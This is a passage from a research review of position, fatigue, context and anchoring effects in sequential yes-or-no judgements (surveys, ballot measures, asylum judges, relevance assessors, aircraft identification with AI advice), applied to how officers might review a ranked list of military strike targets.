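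Newer experiments also find larger effects for opinions. In *Endorsement of Select All versus Forced Choice Response Options*, a US Bureau of Labor Statistics study of 1,008 people, Kaplan, Yu and Williams (2025) found that yes-or-no questions increased endorsement by 3.2 points for apps that people had used to buy things, and by 15.0 points for statements of how they felt about surveys.

Switching to yes-or-no answers sometimes has no effect. Lewis and Sauro (2021), in *Comparison of Select-All-That-Apply Items with Yes/No Forced Choice Items*, asked 201 people about four or six well-known shopping websites. People endorsed 54.1% of the sites in both formats when the yes-or-no items appeared together in a grid. In a second survey, which gave each site its own yes-or-no question, endorsement rose by 3.1 points, which was not statistically significant. Lewis and Sauro suggest that separate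 questions may have larger effects than grids, but that can't fully explain the results, because Thomas and Klein used grids and found an average rise of about 7 points. The lists were also short and the sites familiar, so people may have had little to overlook.

A grid could also introduce context effects on a review screen. Eye-tracking research suggests that people often refer to neighbouring items when they answer one item in a grid. Showing one building at a time would reduce any such effects.

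Telephone surveys offer a rough check on whether people skip items, because an interviewer reads each one aloud. Smyth, Christian and Dillman (2008), in *Does “Yes or No” on the Telephone Mean the Same as “Check-All-That-Apply”*, found almost the same number of yes answers per question by telephone (5.54) and on the web (5.50). If many web respondents had been answering no to items they hadn't read, the web figure should have been lower. Nicolaas and colleagues found about half a yes fewer on the web, out of eight items, but people may also be more agreeable when talking to an interviewer.

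Reversing the question would be a better test of yes-saying. In *Submission of Materials for Select All versus Forced Choice Research Study*, Kaplan (2024) planned to ask some people which statements reflect their feelings about surveys and others which statements do not. If 65% said yes to the first version of a statement and 55% said yes to the second, the total would exceed 100%, which would mean that some people would say yes to either version. An army could run the same test on old cases by asking half of its officers to confirm that a building is a valid target and the other half to confirm that it isn't.

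### Survey lists have no ranker

Survey lists are not ranked by merit, so respondents have little reason to think that the first appliance on the screen is the one they are most likely to own. These experiments therefore provide evidence about attention and answering habits, but not about trust in a ranker.

We also can't learn much from these experiments about attention to long files. Thomas and Klein's respondents spent less than three seconds on each appliance, including the click, and that was enough to read the item and answer it. Yes-or-no questions removed position bias for Pew's personal traits, but they might reduce it much less for an officer with 20 long files, who can rule on each file without opening it.

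Respondents were reporting on themselves, not weighing evidence about something they could not observe, and the researchers usually had no way to check the answers. Callegaro and colleagues found that the few studies that tried were inconclusive. Without known right answers, researchers can count the extra yeses but can't measure discrimination. The careless yeses in the British interviews are at most a hint that the default in the approval formula could be high. A person who wrongly claims to own a multi-cooker loses nothing, while an officer has strong reasons to hesitate before approving a strike.

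## Ballot measures and other real decisions made one after another

Unlike most survey answers, votes have consequences, and many US ballots include both choosing from a list and item-by-item approval. Voters usually choose one name in a race for office, and they vote yes or no on each ballot measure, a proposed law that the public votes on directly. Some states set the order by lottery, so the items at the top should be no better, on average, than those at the bottom.

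### One name from a list

After candidates have registered for an election in California, officials draw the letters of the alphabet at random, and ballots list candidates' names according to that new alphabet. In statewide races, this order applies in the first of 80 districts. In each district after that, the top name moves to the bottom, so every candidate comes first somewhere.

*Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment* (Ho and Imai, 2008) used the lottery to study 473 candidates in elections from 1978 to 2002. In general elections, being listed first raised Democrats' vote share by 0.05 percentage points and lowered Republicans' by 0.06, but neither effect was distinguishable from zero. In primaries, where several candidates share a party and voters can't use the label to tell them apart, being listed first raised Democrats' share by 1.9 points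 and Republicans' by 2.2. In 7 of 59 primaries, the runner-up's gain from being listed first may have been larger than the winning margin.

Voters seem to rely on position when they know little else. *Rational Inattention and the Size of Government* (Firoozi and Carney, 2025) found that being listed first gained candidates an average of 1.5 points across 23,000 local elections in California. The gain was near zero for mayors and about 4 points for little-noticed offices such as public finance officer. *Alphabet Soup* (Freeder, de Benedictis-Kessner and Bernhard, 2025) also found that first-listed candidates got more votes, but its 29,000 elections come from the same state and mostly the same years, so it adds little independent evidence.

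Randomizing the order can still mislead if the order is drawn only once. Earlier researchers had reported that George W. Bush did about nine points better in California in 2000 where he was listed first on the ballot than where he was listed last. Ho and Imai found that the districts that listed him first also happened to have more registered Republicans. An army that shuffled a target list once and gave every officer the same order would run a similar risk, because a few strong files might land near the top by chance.

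In some places, voters have reason to infer something from the order of candidates. Belloni, Fang and Pekeč (2025) studied judicial elections in North Carolina, where some races show the candidates' parties and others don't. Partisan voters use the order of the parties in the labelled races to guess the candidates' parties in the unlabelled ones, and if the two orders differ, they may vote for the wrong candidate. This is the closest parallel in these elections to trust in a ranker. The order set by California's alphabet lottery contains no information about the candidates, although some voters may not know that.

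### Voters with votes to spare

Voters may favour the first name because they stop reading once they find somebody acceptable. Or they may read the whole list but think hardest about the first name. The difference matters for target review, because an officer who has to rule on every building can't stop early, but he can still give some files more thought than others.

Meredith and Salant (2012), in *On the Causes and Consequences of Ballot Order Effects*, tested the stopping explanation on 7,846 California city council and school board races. In many of these races, voters could elect two or three people. First-listed candidates won 55.1% of the races, but would have won 50.3% if order made no difference.

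Suppose a voter with three votes reads down a list of six names and votes for each acceptable one. If she finds only two, she must have read to the end and would have chosen the same two in any order. If she uses all three votes, she may have stopped early, but not before the third name. Early stopping therefore can't give the first name listed an advantage over the second in any race with more than one winner, because nobody runs out of votes before reaching the second name.

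Candidates listed first still had a large advantage. In the 3,402 races with at least two winners and two losers, candidates listed first won 52.3% of the time, those listed second 45.4% and those listed third 43.9%. Without any effect of order, each figure would have been about 45.5%. Early stopping also implies that second place's lead over third should be larger when there are two winners than when there are three. It was slightly smaller, though the difference was small enough to be chance.

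Records from one school board race suggest that most voters realised they had more than one vote, though some may not have. The records cover 1,313 voters, who had three votes each. Of those who voted in that race, 66% cast all three votes and 25% cast only one. Meredith and Salant also calculated that if everyone cast a single vote and stopped at the first acceptable name, the gap between second and third place would be about three-quarters of the gap between first and second. The actual gap between second and third was only a fifth of the gap between first and second.

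This is good but indirect evidence that early stopping is not the whole explanation. Meredith and Salant compared winners by position and did not check whether the individual voters who left votes unused also favoured the top of the list.

In races with five or more candidates, being listed first was worth about 2.5 points of vote share to weak candidates and 4.4 points to strong ones. Blindly ticking the first box would help both equally, so it doesn't explain the results either. Firoozi and Carney found that the gain was about three times as large for incumbents as for other candidates. They think voters scan down the list for the first person who looks qualified. This is the stopping explanation again, and it doesn't easily explain the gap between first and second place. Meredith and Salant suggest that voters may think more deeply about the names they consider early.

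If they are right, the effect could also occur in target review, but in the opposite direction. Someone who thinks longer about a candidate may come up with more reasons to vote for them, whereas an officer who thinks longer about the bakery's file should find more reasons to reject it.

Some evidence also suggests that being listed first on the ballot helps weaker candidates win. Winners who had been listed first were 1.4 percentage points more likely than other winners to run again and lose. But they were also somewhat less likely to drop out before the next election, which offsets much of the difference.

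### Yes or no to every measure

In 2012, allies of California's governor persuaded the legislature to change the law so that his tax measure would come first among 11 on the ballot. Politicians have long believed that voters are more likely to approve measures near the top. Matsusaka (2016), in *Ballot order effects in direct democracy elections*, points out that explanations for order effects in candidate races don't easily apply to ballot measures. A voter who tires partway through the measures might skip the rest, but it is less obvious why she would vote no.

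Matsusaka describes two possible reasons. People deciding on a proposal may begin by looking for arguments in its favour, and find fewer when they are tired. Alternatively, tired people may prefer whatever seems safe, which on a ballot measure usually means leaving the law as it is. In the approval formula, either would give voters a low default.

Across 678 California ballot measures from 1958 to 2014, approval fell by about 0.5 percentage points with each place down the ballot. But for most of that period the state listed the legislature's proposals above those from citizens, and voters approved 72% of the legislature's proposals and 37% of the citizens'. When Matsusaka controlled for the type of measure, the fall shrank by about half. This confounding is stronger in a ranked target list, because the ranking is meant to put the best candidates first.

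Texas avoids this problem by drawing lots for the order of its measures. Among 240 measures from 1986 to 2015, position had almost no relation to approval. When Matsusaka compared measures on the same ballot, approval rose by 0.20 percentage points for each place further down, with a standard error of 0.15. Two standard errors either side of that estimate range from a loss of 0.1 points per place to a gain of 0.5. At the low end of that range, the last of 16 measures would get about 1.5 points less approval than the first.

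For California, he compared the vote on 242 measures with earlier opinion polls, since the pollsters asked about only some of the measures and often in a different order. Measures lost 0.07 points for each place further down the ballot, but the range was from a loss of 0.31 to a gain of 0.17, so a loss of 4 points between the top and bottom of a 14-measure ballot is still possible.

These results could hold even if voters paid less attention to later measures, because Matsusaka calculated approval as the share of yes votes among those who voted yes or no. Suppose 100 voters consider the first measure and 60 approve it. By the last measure, 20 have stopped paying attention and leave it blank, and 48 of the other 80 approve it. Approval is 60% both times. If the ballot had forced those 20 to answer, approval of the last measure could have been anywhere from 48% to 68%.

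Ballot measures therefore give a tired voter a way out that an officer who must rule on every building lacks.

### Place in the list and length of the list

Augenblick and Nicholson (2016), in *Ballot Position, Choice Fatigue, and Voter Behaviour*, found that voters tire. They compared precincts in San Diego County from 1992 to 2002. State measures came after the candidate races on the ballot, and some precincts had more races than others. If one precinct was electing a state senator and its neighbour wasn't, the same measure appeared one place lower on the first precinct's ballot.

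Voters who had faced more decisions were more likely to abstain, to keep the status quo or to pick the first-listed candidate. Matsusaka reports that a measure's approval fell by 0.12 points with each place further down the ballot. Augenblick and Nicholson estimated that, without fatigue, abstentions would have been 8% lower and 6% of the measures would have passed instead of failing.

An effect of 0.12 points per place can decide a vote only if the measure is far down the ballot and the vote is close. A measure with 25 contests above it would lose about 3 points. Matsusaka doubts the 6% figure because he reads it as a forecast for measures placed above every candidate race, and no measure in San Diego ever appeared there. In a similar calculation for Texas, he found that moving every measure to the top of the list of measures would have changed at most one of 240 results.

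He also argues that the two studies measure different things. In San Diego, the whole block of measures moved up or down together, whereas he compared places within the block. He is right, but this doesn't fully resolve the conflict. If every decision tires voters a little, the twentieth measure should do worse because of the 19 measures above it as well as any candidate races.

The San Diego effect may be too small to show up in Matsusaka's data. A loss of 0.12 points per place is well inside his range for California and only just outside his range for measures on the same Texas ballot. An extra candidate race also lengthened the San Diego ballot while pushing the measures down it, so the lost approvals could come from the total number of decisions rather than the number that came before the measures.

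Matsusaka found signs of such an effect. Each additional measure on a ballot was associated with lower approval for all the measures on it, by 0.4 points in Texas and 0.3 points in California. Ballot length was not randomly assigned, so long ballots may contain more weak proposals. Weak proposals seem less likely to explain the California figure, because the comparison with earlier polls already accounts for much of a measure's unpopularity.

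A long list could lower approval even for the measures at the top if voters don't work through it in order. Matsusaka suggests they may arrive with a few measures in mind, vote on those, and reject the rest. They may also resent being asked so many questions and vote against all of them.

For a review screen, it matters whether approval depends on a building's place in the list or on the list's length. If it depends on length, an officer with 20 buildings might approve a smaller share of them than an officer with five, and that share would be about the same throughout his list. A researcher who compared only the top and bottom of the list would miss the effect. Shuffling the list would not help, but shortening it might.

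### An experiment that varied both

Bechard, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2024), in *Voter Approval of Bond Referendums*, varied a proposal's place on the ballot and the ballot's length separately. They asked 732 people in the waiting rooms of Rhode Island's motor vehicle offices to vote on an imaginary ballot with one, three or five proposals for the state to borrow money. All the proposals appeared on one screen, in random order.

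Support for the land conservation proposal was 13.5 points lower on a ballot of three proposals than when the proposal appeared alone, and 23.5 points lower on a ballot of five. Support for affordable housing did not clearly change with the number of proposals, but it fell by 3.7 to 3.9 points with each place down the list. Among people who saw all five proposals, support fell by an average of 2.8 points per place, or about 11 points from first to fifth.

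| Study | What changed | Change in approval, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Matsusaka, Texas | One place lower among the measures | +0.20, not clearly different from zero |
| Matsusaka, California | One place lower among the measures | −0.07, not clearly different from zero |
| Matsusaka, Texas | One more measure on the ballot | −0.40 |
| Matsusaka, California | One more measure on the ballot | −0.30 |
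| Augenblick and Nicholson, San Diego | One more candidate race above the measures | −0.12 |
| Bechard and colleagues, imaginary ballots | One place lower among five proposals | −2.76 |

The experiment is the only one of these studies that found a large effect of position, and the only one in which the votes didn't count. Fatigue is an unlikely explanation, since there were only five short proposals. Respondents may have become less willing to borrow again after approving a proposal or two, although the total cost of the other proposals had no detectable effect on their answers. If earlier approvals did make them less willing, the proposals were competing with each other even though each had its own yes-or-no vote. Officers could likewise become less willing to approve later strikes if they felt they had already approved enough that day.

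An earlier poll experiment on borrowing proposals, which Matsusaka also describes, found no such pattern. In 1994, pollsters asked half of 832 Californians about four proposals in random order and the other half in ballot order. The last proposal on the ballot did nearly five points better in ballot order than in random order, though it should have done worse if being near the top helped. With about 400 people in each half, a gap of that size could easily be chance.

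### The influence of the previous case

Asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires have to rule on every case, and nobody has ranked the cases by merit. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016), in *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, found that all three groups were less likely to make a decision if they had made the same one in the previous case.

The gambler's fallacy is the belief that a coin which has just landed heads is due to land tails. In Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2014), a preliminary version of the paper, the decision-maker imagines that cases are drawn from a small urn and not put back. If the urn holds eight valid targets and two invalid ones, an officer starts out expecting an 80% chance that a building is valid. After one approval he thinks seven of the remaining nine are valid, or 78%, and after two approvals, six of eight, or 75%. If he rejects the first building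 instead, he thinks eight of the remaining nine are valid, or 89%. He combines this expectation with what he sees in the file, so it matters most when the file is unclear.

The preliminary version gives details for each group.

- US asylum courts assign cases to judges at random, and the judges take them in the order of filing. Up to 2% of decisions would have gone the other way without the influence of the previous case.
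- In an experiment in India, loan officers reviewed real applications in random order. The figure was as high as 9% among officers who received flat pay and whose approval rates were not extreme.
- Umpires were 1.5 points less likely to call a pitch a strike if they had just called one. The effect was twice as large for pitches near the edge of the strike zone, where the right call is less obvious.

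These percentages count changed decisions, and the underlying shift in approval rates is larger. If a judge grants a share $a$ of cases, and is less likely by $\beta$ to grant one straight after a grant than after a denial, the share of changed decisions is

$$2\beta a(1-a)$$

If a judge grants half of all cases and 2% of decisions are changed, a grant lowers the next applicant's chance by 4 percentage points.

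Some of these decisions were certainly mistakes, since researchers could check them against how the loans had turned out and where each pitch had gone. They couldn't check the asylum judges' decisions this way, but the courts assign cases at random, so one applicant's success should not make the next one's less likely.

Other explanations fit less well. Umpires might want to make up for a doubtful call against one team, but the effect was just as strong after obvious, correct calls. Judges might have an informal quota, but the latest decision still mattered after Chen and colleagues controlled for the share of recent cases the judge had granted. They could not completely rule out a context effect from the previous case.

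The previous case influenced asylum decisions even though applicants who lost faced deportation. The experimenters randomly assigned loan officers to different pay schemes, and stronger rewards for accuracy reduced the influence of the previous application. Officers who spent longer on an application were also less influenced by the one before, though they may have differed in other ways.

On a randomly ordered target list, this habit should produce no trend in approvals down the list, because number 5 is as likely as number 15 to follow an approval. But a good ranker creates long runs by putting mostly valid targets at the top and more invalid ones at the bottom. After seven approvals, an officer might feel that number 8 was due for a rejection. After several rejections near the end, he might approve a home at number 19 on thin evidence. For buildings of equal merit, his approval rate would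 then rise down the list, the opposite of the pattern in clicks.

An officer who knows that software has sorted the list should expect runs of similar cases, and may not make this mistake. The judges, loan officers and umpires had no ranking to explain such runs, so their behaviour is a better guide to how officers would handle a shuffled list than a sorted one.

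## Document reviewers who judge every item in ranked order

Some document reviewers, unlike asylum judges and loan officers, rule on items that software has ranked. Zhang's *Increasing the Efficiency of High-Recall Information Retrieval* describes searches that aim to find nearly every relevant document for a lawsuit or a systematic review of research. In these searches, people keep assessing documents that machine learning has selected. This is the closest civilian task to Tuesday's review of 20 buildings, with "relevant" in place of "approve".

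### How researchers build and sort the queue

Most of the experiments come from researchers who test search engines. To find out which documents are relevant to a search topic, they merge the top results from many engines into a pool and have people label every document in it. One topic was the details of Google's firing of the researcher Timnit Gebru.

These reviewers, called assessors, can work through the pool in different orders. TREC, a long-running US series of search evaluations, traditionally sorts it by document identifier to hide which documents the engines ranked highly, because its organisers feared that assessors who knew would overrate those documents. NTCIR, a similar series based in Japan, puts the documents returned by the most engines first and breaks ties by how high the engines ranked them. Its organisers hoped that assessors would quickly learn what a relevant document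 looks like, then work faster and agree more.

TREC's organisers were concerned enough about reviewers trusting the ranker to hide the information that such trust depends on, so their data can't show how strong the effect would have been.

### A quarter of a million labels

Sakai, Tao and Zeng (2022), in *Relevance Assessments for Web Search Evaluation*, compared labelling pages in NTCIR's ranked order with labelling them in random order. Their original article contained a major bug, and the figures below come from the corrected version. They hired 24 computer science students to label web pages for 160 topics, with about 200 pages per topic. Eight students labelled each page, four in ranked order and four in random order, which produced 259,000 labels. The students marked each page as highly relevant, relevant or nonrelevant, and the screen then showed the next page.

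Sakai and colleagues paid the reviewers for 20 seconds per page however long they took, so the reviewers had some reason to rush. They spent about 14.5 seconds per page in both the ranked and random orders. In the randomly ordered lists, late pages were as good on average as early ones, so relevant labels should have become rarer further down if the reviewers had tired and started rejecting pages they hadn't read. Sakai and colleagues plotted the labels for the first 128 positions and found no clear trend.

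The totals support the same conclusion. If tired students had rejected pages near the bottom of the list without reading them, they would have found fewer relevant pages in random order than in ranked order, because a ranked list has few relevant pages at the bottom. But the shares of each label were much the same in both orders.

This is good evidence that limited attention doesn't necessarily produce an approval gradient when people have to answer every item. It doesn't prove that the students read the last pages as carefully as the first, because their approval rate would also stay level if they started guessing "relevant" about as often as usual. The students could also take breaks whenever they liked over two months, unlike an officer whose strike list is due that evening.

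### Whether the students could trust the ranking

When students judged pages in ranked order, they labelled far more of them relevant near the top. Sakai and colleagues offer two explanations, which could both be true. The ranking may have been accurate, or students may have overrated the pages they saw early. They thought the sharp contrast with the randomly ordered lists suggested that pages near the top look relevant at first sight. But any good ranking would produce this contrast, even if order had no effect on students' judgement.

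A better test would compare labels for the same page. Each page has four labels from each order, so an analyst could check whether students called the first page in each ranked list relevant more often than they did when the same page appeared at a random position. The researchers have released the data.

Their indirect evidence comes from using the labels to rank the search engines. They scored the similarity of two rankings on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. On one standard measure of search quality, the average similarity was 0.89 between two sets of random-order labels and 0.92 between two sets of ranked-order labels, but 0.84 between one of each. Ranked order seems to have shifted the relevant labels towards pages that many engines ranked highly, while hardly changing how many pages got them. However, one of the four random-order sets agreed with the ranked-order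 sets as closely as with the other random-order sets.

Even if students did favour the top pages, they may not have done so because they trusted the ranker. The researchers told them only that their labels would help to evaluate web search, and the students didn't know that some lists were ranked and others random. Each student received a mixture of both, so position was an unreliable guide. Some may have noticed partway down a list that the good pages had come first, but the shoppers in Fong and colleagues' experiments learned such patterns slowly. The study is therefore a good test of limited attention but a poor test of trust in the ranker.

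### Assessors who wrote the questions themselves

The students had to guess what somebody else wanted to know. In *On the Ordering of Pooled Web Pages, Gold Assessments, and Bronze Assessments* (2023), Sakai, Tao and colleagues instead judged 10,333 pages for 50 topics they had written themselves. They saw the pages in ranked order for 25 topics and in random order for the other 25, without being told which was which.

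| Topic creators' results | Ranked order | Random order |
|---|---|---|
| Pages labelled relevant or highly relevant | 31.0% | 30.5% |
| Average time per page | 25.7 seconds | 27.4 seconds |
| Time to find the first relevant page | 80 seconds | 121 seconds |

Order again made little difference to the number of relevant labels or the time per page. The creators found their first relevant page sooner in ranked order, as expected when good pages come first.

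Sakai and colleagues treat the creators' labels as essentially correct, and so conclude that the pages at the top of the ranked lists often really were relevant. That is probably true, but the creators had also worked through those lists in ranked order, so the order may have influenced their labels.

The creators also made mistakes. In ranked order, they had rejected 218 pages that two other assessors had both called relevant, with at least one assessor calling each page highly relevant. When the creators looked at these pages again, they decided that almost half were relevant. Knowing that two people had disagreed with them may have swayed them. Still, these were experts with a personal interest in the answer, and they seem to have wrongly rejected about a hundred pages, so an officer's rejections are worth rechecking as well as his approvals.

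### The same document among strong and weak neighbours

Neighbouring documents can affect judgements more clearly than position does. In *Impact of Review-Set Selection on Human Assessment for Text Classification*, Roegiest and Cormack (2016) had some people judge documents mixed with others that software had selected as likely to be relevant. Other people judged the same documents mixed with ones chosen at random or ones the software could not confidently classify. People called the same documents relevant 42% of the time in the first setting and 54% in the others.

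This is a large context effect: the same document looked worse when the documents around it were strong. The effect doesn't seem to come from haste, because Roegiest reports no substantial difference in how long people took in *On Design and Evaluation of High-Recall Retrieval Systems for Electronic Discovery*.

An earlier experiment is consistent with this. In *Human performance and retrieval precision revisited*, Smucker and Jethani (2010) found that people were more likely to judge a document relevant in a list with few relevant documents than in a list with many.

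In *Effect of Prevalence on Relevance Assessing Behaviour*, Jethani (2011) set the share of relevant documents at 10%, 50% or 90%. People made the most mistakes at 90% and the fewest at 50%, though the difference between 10% and 50% was not statistically significant.

The result at 90% is surprising because knowing that nearly everything is relevant should make a reviewer's task easier. In the earlier example, an officer would make about 9 mistakes per 100 files if he used the fact that 90% of the buildings were valid, and about 23 if he ignored it. If he ignored it and the surrounding strong files also raised his threshold by 0.3 standard deviations, he would make about 31 mistakes, 29 of them wrong rejections.

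### Contrast with neighbours against trust in rank

At the top of a ranked list, trust in the ranking and contrast between files push an officer in opposite directions. Suppose the third-ranked building has a mediocre file. The officer's trust in the software makes him more willing to approve it, but the file looks thin after the two excellent ones he has just read. Near the bottom, the low rank would make him less willing to approve the same file, but the weaker files around it would make it look better.

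The two effects could cancel out. If the scores people give documents follow a bell curve, raising the threshold by about 0.3 standard deviations would produce a drop from 54% to 42%. In the touch experiments described earlier, knowing that a stimulus was likely lowered people's thresholds by 0.21. An officer who showed both effects at those sizes, and had a threshold of 0 at the bottom of the list, would approve about 75% of valid targets at the top and 77% at the bottom. His approvals would look free of position bias even though both rank and neighbours had influenced them. An officer who moved his threshold the full optimal distance, which was 1.46 in the earlier example, would still clearly favour the top.

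Shuffling the list while still showing each building's priority could therefore make the bias worse, because high-priority files would no longer appear among strong ones, which offset the effect of trust. An experiment could separate the two causes by placing a mediocre file among weak ones and varying only the priority shown beside it.

It is harder to explain why documents should produce the opposite result from visual search, where Caruso and colleagues found that people demanded less evidence when targets were common. One likely reason is that a bag either contains a weapon or doesn't, and many participants learned the answer after each trial. "Relevant" has no fixed boundary, so people may set one by comparing documents with each other. An officer's task is closer to searching bags if he asks whether a building holds weapons, and closer to reviewing documents if he asks whether the evidence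 is strong enough.

The documents shown near an item may also affect more than the ruling on that item. In the systems that Zhang describes, the software uses each label to improve its next selection. If target software learned from officers' rulings in the same way, and officers rejected valid targets only because strong ones appeared near them in the list, the software would learn to rank similar buildings lower.

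### How the first documents set a standard

Contrast can also depend on where a reviewer starts. In *Order effects*, Eisenberg and Barry (1988) had people score 15 document descriptions for one query, ordered either from most to least relevant or the reverse. People avoided very high and very low scores early on, apparently to save them for later, so those who began with the best documents scored them too low.

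In 2004, Huang and Wang ran a similar experiment with between 5 and 75 documents. They found no order effects with 5 or with 75, and suspected that people judging 75 were too exhausted to consider their answers carefully.

Both experiments used a seven-point scale, and Sakai and colleagues think this is the main reason people held back from giving high scores early. It is hard to give a 7 before seeing the other documents. An officer who can only approve or reject targets has no higher score to save for later. But he might still hold back if he had only enough missiles for ten buildings, because each early approval would use one up.

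In 2013, Scholer, Kelly and colleagues tested how long an early impression lasts. Participants judged 20 opening documents of high, medium or low relevance, then 28 more. The relevance of the opening documents affected how people rated the later ones, a result similar to Eisenberg and Barry's. The researchers argued that people form a standard from the first documents they see and adjust it as they meet a wider range.

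In a ranked list, an officer who adjusts his standard quickly will grow more lenient as the files get weaker, and so approve more mediocre files near the bottom. If he instead keeps the standard he formed on the first five files, he will judge the whole list strictly, and a mediocre file at number 15 will be less likely to be approved than if he had started at the bottom.

Language models show a similar effect. *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (2024) used the same design with models that judged documents in batches, and the models scored identical later documents differently depending on which documents opened the batch. The effect evidently doesn't require tiredness. If an army added a language model as a second reviewer, and both reviewers worked through the files in the same order, the model might repeat the first reviewer's bias.

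### The influence of the last document

Shokouhi, White and Yilmaz (2015), in *Anchoring and Adjustment in Relevance Estimation*, used crowd workers and the Bing search engine and found that assessors tended to label a document differently depending on the relevance of the one they had just labelled. Thomas, Kazai and colleagues (2022), in *The Crowd is Made of People*, also found anchoring in large-scale labelling, along with effects of fatigue, time of day and day of the week.

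Some evidence suggests that assessors repeat their previous judgement instead of reacting against what they have just seen. Scholer, Turpin and Sanderson, in *Quantifying Test Collection Quality Based on the Consistency of Relevance Judgements*, examined TREC's records and found what they call "assessment inertia". This seems to conflict with contrast effects and with asylum judges' tendency to alternate their decisions.

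The conflict may be smaller than it looks. TREC's assessors worked in identifier order, which can put similar documents side by side, so a run of identical answers may be correct. Roegiest and Cormack compared judgements of the same documents alongside different ones, so their result is better evidence about the effect of neighbours. Both effects could also occur in the same person. A bored officer might press "approve" several times in a row and still, when he stops to think, judge a file against the ones before it.

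### Reviewers who contradict themselves

TREC's pools contain many duplicates and near-duplicates, so researchers can check whether an assessor judges both copies the same way. Scholer, Turpin and Sanderson examined pairs in which an assessor had called at least one copy relevant. With relevance reduced to yes or no, the assessor had rejected the other copy in 15% to 19% of those pairs.

Sanderson, Scholer and Turpin (2010) found in *Relatively Relevant* that the two copies were farther apart in the queue, on average, when their labels contradicted each other. In one large collection of US government web pages, the average distance was 165 documents for pairs with consistent labels and 248 for pairs with inconsistent labels. In another web collection, the distances were 207 and 455. Assessors' standards seem to drift as they forget how they judged earlier documents.

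Drift mostly affected borderline cases. In the second web collection, when an assessor had called one copy highly relevant and the other not relevant at all, the two were only slightly further apart than pairs judged consistently, so these reversals look more like ordinary slips than drift.

An officer with a daily list of 20 buildings won't review hundreds of files in one sitting, but his standards may still drift over a month. An army could measure this easily by putting old files back into the queue. If he approved a building in week one and rejected the same file in week four, at least one ruling was wrong, whatever was in the building.

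### Whether ranked order makes reviewers agree

NTCIR's organisers expected ranked order to increase agreement between assessors, but the evidence looks contradictory. A pilot study by Damessie and colleagues, *The Effect of Document Order and Topic Difficulty on Assessor Agreement* (2016), found more agreement when assessors judged documents in identifier order than in decreasing order of relevance. In 2018, Damessie and colleagues found more agreement in ranked order than in random order.

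Identifier order isn't random, though. Identifiers often begin with a code for the document's source, so documents from the same source appear together, and the relevant ones can form small clusters. Damessie and colleagues noticed this and used a truly random order in 2018. Both results could be right if clusters help assessors most, a ranking helps somewhat and a random order helps least. Clusters may help because Sanderson and colleagues found that assessors judged similar documents more consistently when they saw them close together.

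The benefit of ranked over random order is still doubtful. The 2018 experiment covered only 240 topic-document pairs. With 32,375 pairs, Sakai and colleagues found agreement of 0.433 in random order and 0.423 in ranked order, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The four students who judged a topic in random order all saw the same random order, so any context effects would have pushed them in the same direction.

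The 2023 study's results seem to favour ranked order. Two other assessors, a student and a professional labeller, also judged every page, always in ranked order. At least one of the two rejected 24% of the pages that the topic creator had called relevant when the creator had also used ranked order (383 of 1,592), and 39% when the creator had used random order (613 of 1,587). Sakai and colleagues attribute the difference to the order.

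But the two sets of figures come from different topics, and those in the second set may have been harder. The student and the professional always used ranked order, yet they also disagreed with each other more often on the second set. They disagreed on 29% of the pages that the creator had called relevant, compared with 19% in the first set. When the researchers measured agreement topic by topic, the differences were not statistically significant.

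Agreement between reviewers is also a poor measure of their accuracy. If two officers review the same list in the same order, an excellent file at number 2 may lead both to reject a valid building at number 3. A commander would mistake these for two independent rejections. Showing the second officer the list in a different order would make this shared mistake less likely, though the officers might also disagree more.

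### Documents are not targets

People disagree about relevance even when they are careful. Sanderson and colleagues cite comparisons in which different assessors' sets of relevant documents overlapped by only 0.33 to 0.49, where 1 would mean identical sets. Roegiest and Cormack call relevance "malleable" and warn against treating any set of labels as the truth. When context affects these judgements, the effect may partly be a reasonable change of standard, because a passable web page is more useful when there is nothing better. This reasoning doesn't carry over to approving targets, because whether a building is a weapons store doesn't depend on how weak the other files on the list are.

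Mistakes about web pages also do very little harm. Researchers who compare search engines can tolerate many of them, since the engines usually rank in much the same order whichever assessor's labels are used. The students had no reason to agonise over a page they could read in 15 seconds, and they could change their answers, though they did so only four to eight times per topic. An officer has more to read and his mistakes matter far more, so he may resist the influence of neighbouring files better than the students did. He will find this hardest when the evidence is borderline, or when he must decide whether a building's military value justifies the expected harm to civilians, because those questions have no fixed boundary either.

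## Experiments on accepting or rejecting machine recommendations

The students who labelled web pages for Sakai and colleagues didn't know that software had sorted some of the lists, so they had no machine recommendation to trust. In other experiments, people see a machine's recommendation to accept or reject an item, then make their own decision. These experiments test most directly whether a machine's endorsement changes a yes-or-no judgement, but nearly all of them don't use a ranked list.

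### Friendly and enemy aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own military or to an enemy's. Participants practised on five aircraft with feedback, then identified ten more, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and part of the aircraft hidden. After most answers, a supposed team member gave its own identification, and participants could keep or change their first answer. The adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and the instructions described it as either extensively tested or still in testing. The researchers randomised whether its advice was right.

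People changed their answer 23% of the time. Random advice should contradict about half of first answers, so if people rarely changed an answer that matched the advice, they switched in nearly half of the cases where the advice differed.

They had little reason to trust their own answers, though. They got an average of 2.65 of the five practice aircraft right, when guessing would have averaged 2.5. Someone who knows she is close to guessing loses nothing by taking advice that might be good. People who got every practice aircraft right changed their answers on AI advice 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got none right.

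In the statistical model, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers on AI advice 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about what AI can do. But a change of answer could be an improvement or a mistake, so a low rate may reflect either good judgement or stubbornness.

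### The same test at West Point

In 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age from the earlier survey who had attended university. The main results cover the easier aircraft, which participants could identify from the visible features.

According to the paper, cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and rejected correct advice in 44.4%. For civilians, the figures were 9.0% and 45.1%. Taken at face value, these figures mean that both groups trusted the AI far too little.

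But the paper's totals, 516 and 1,592 trials, roughly equal the number of easier aircraft on which people received any AI advice, so they seem to include trials in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer. A cadet who kept her correct answer after seeing that the AI agreed would then count as having rejected correct advice. This makes the 44% and 45% poor evidence of distrust.

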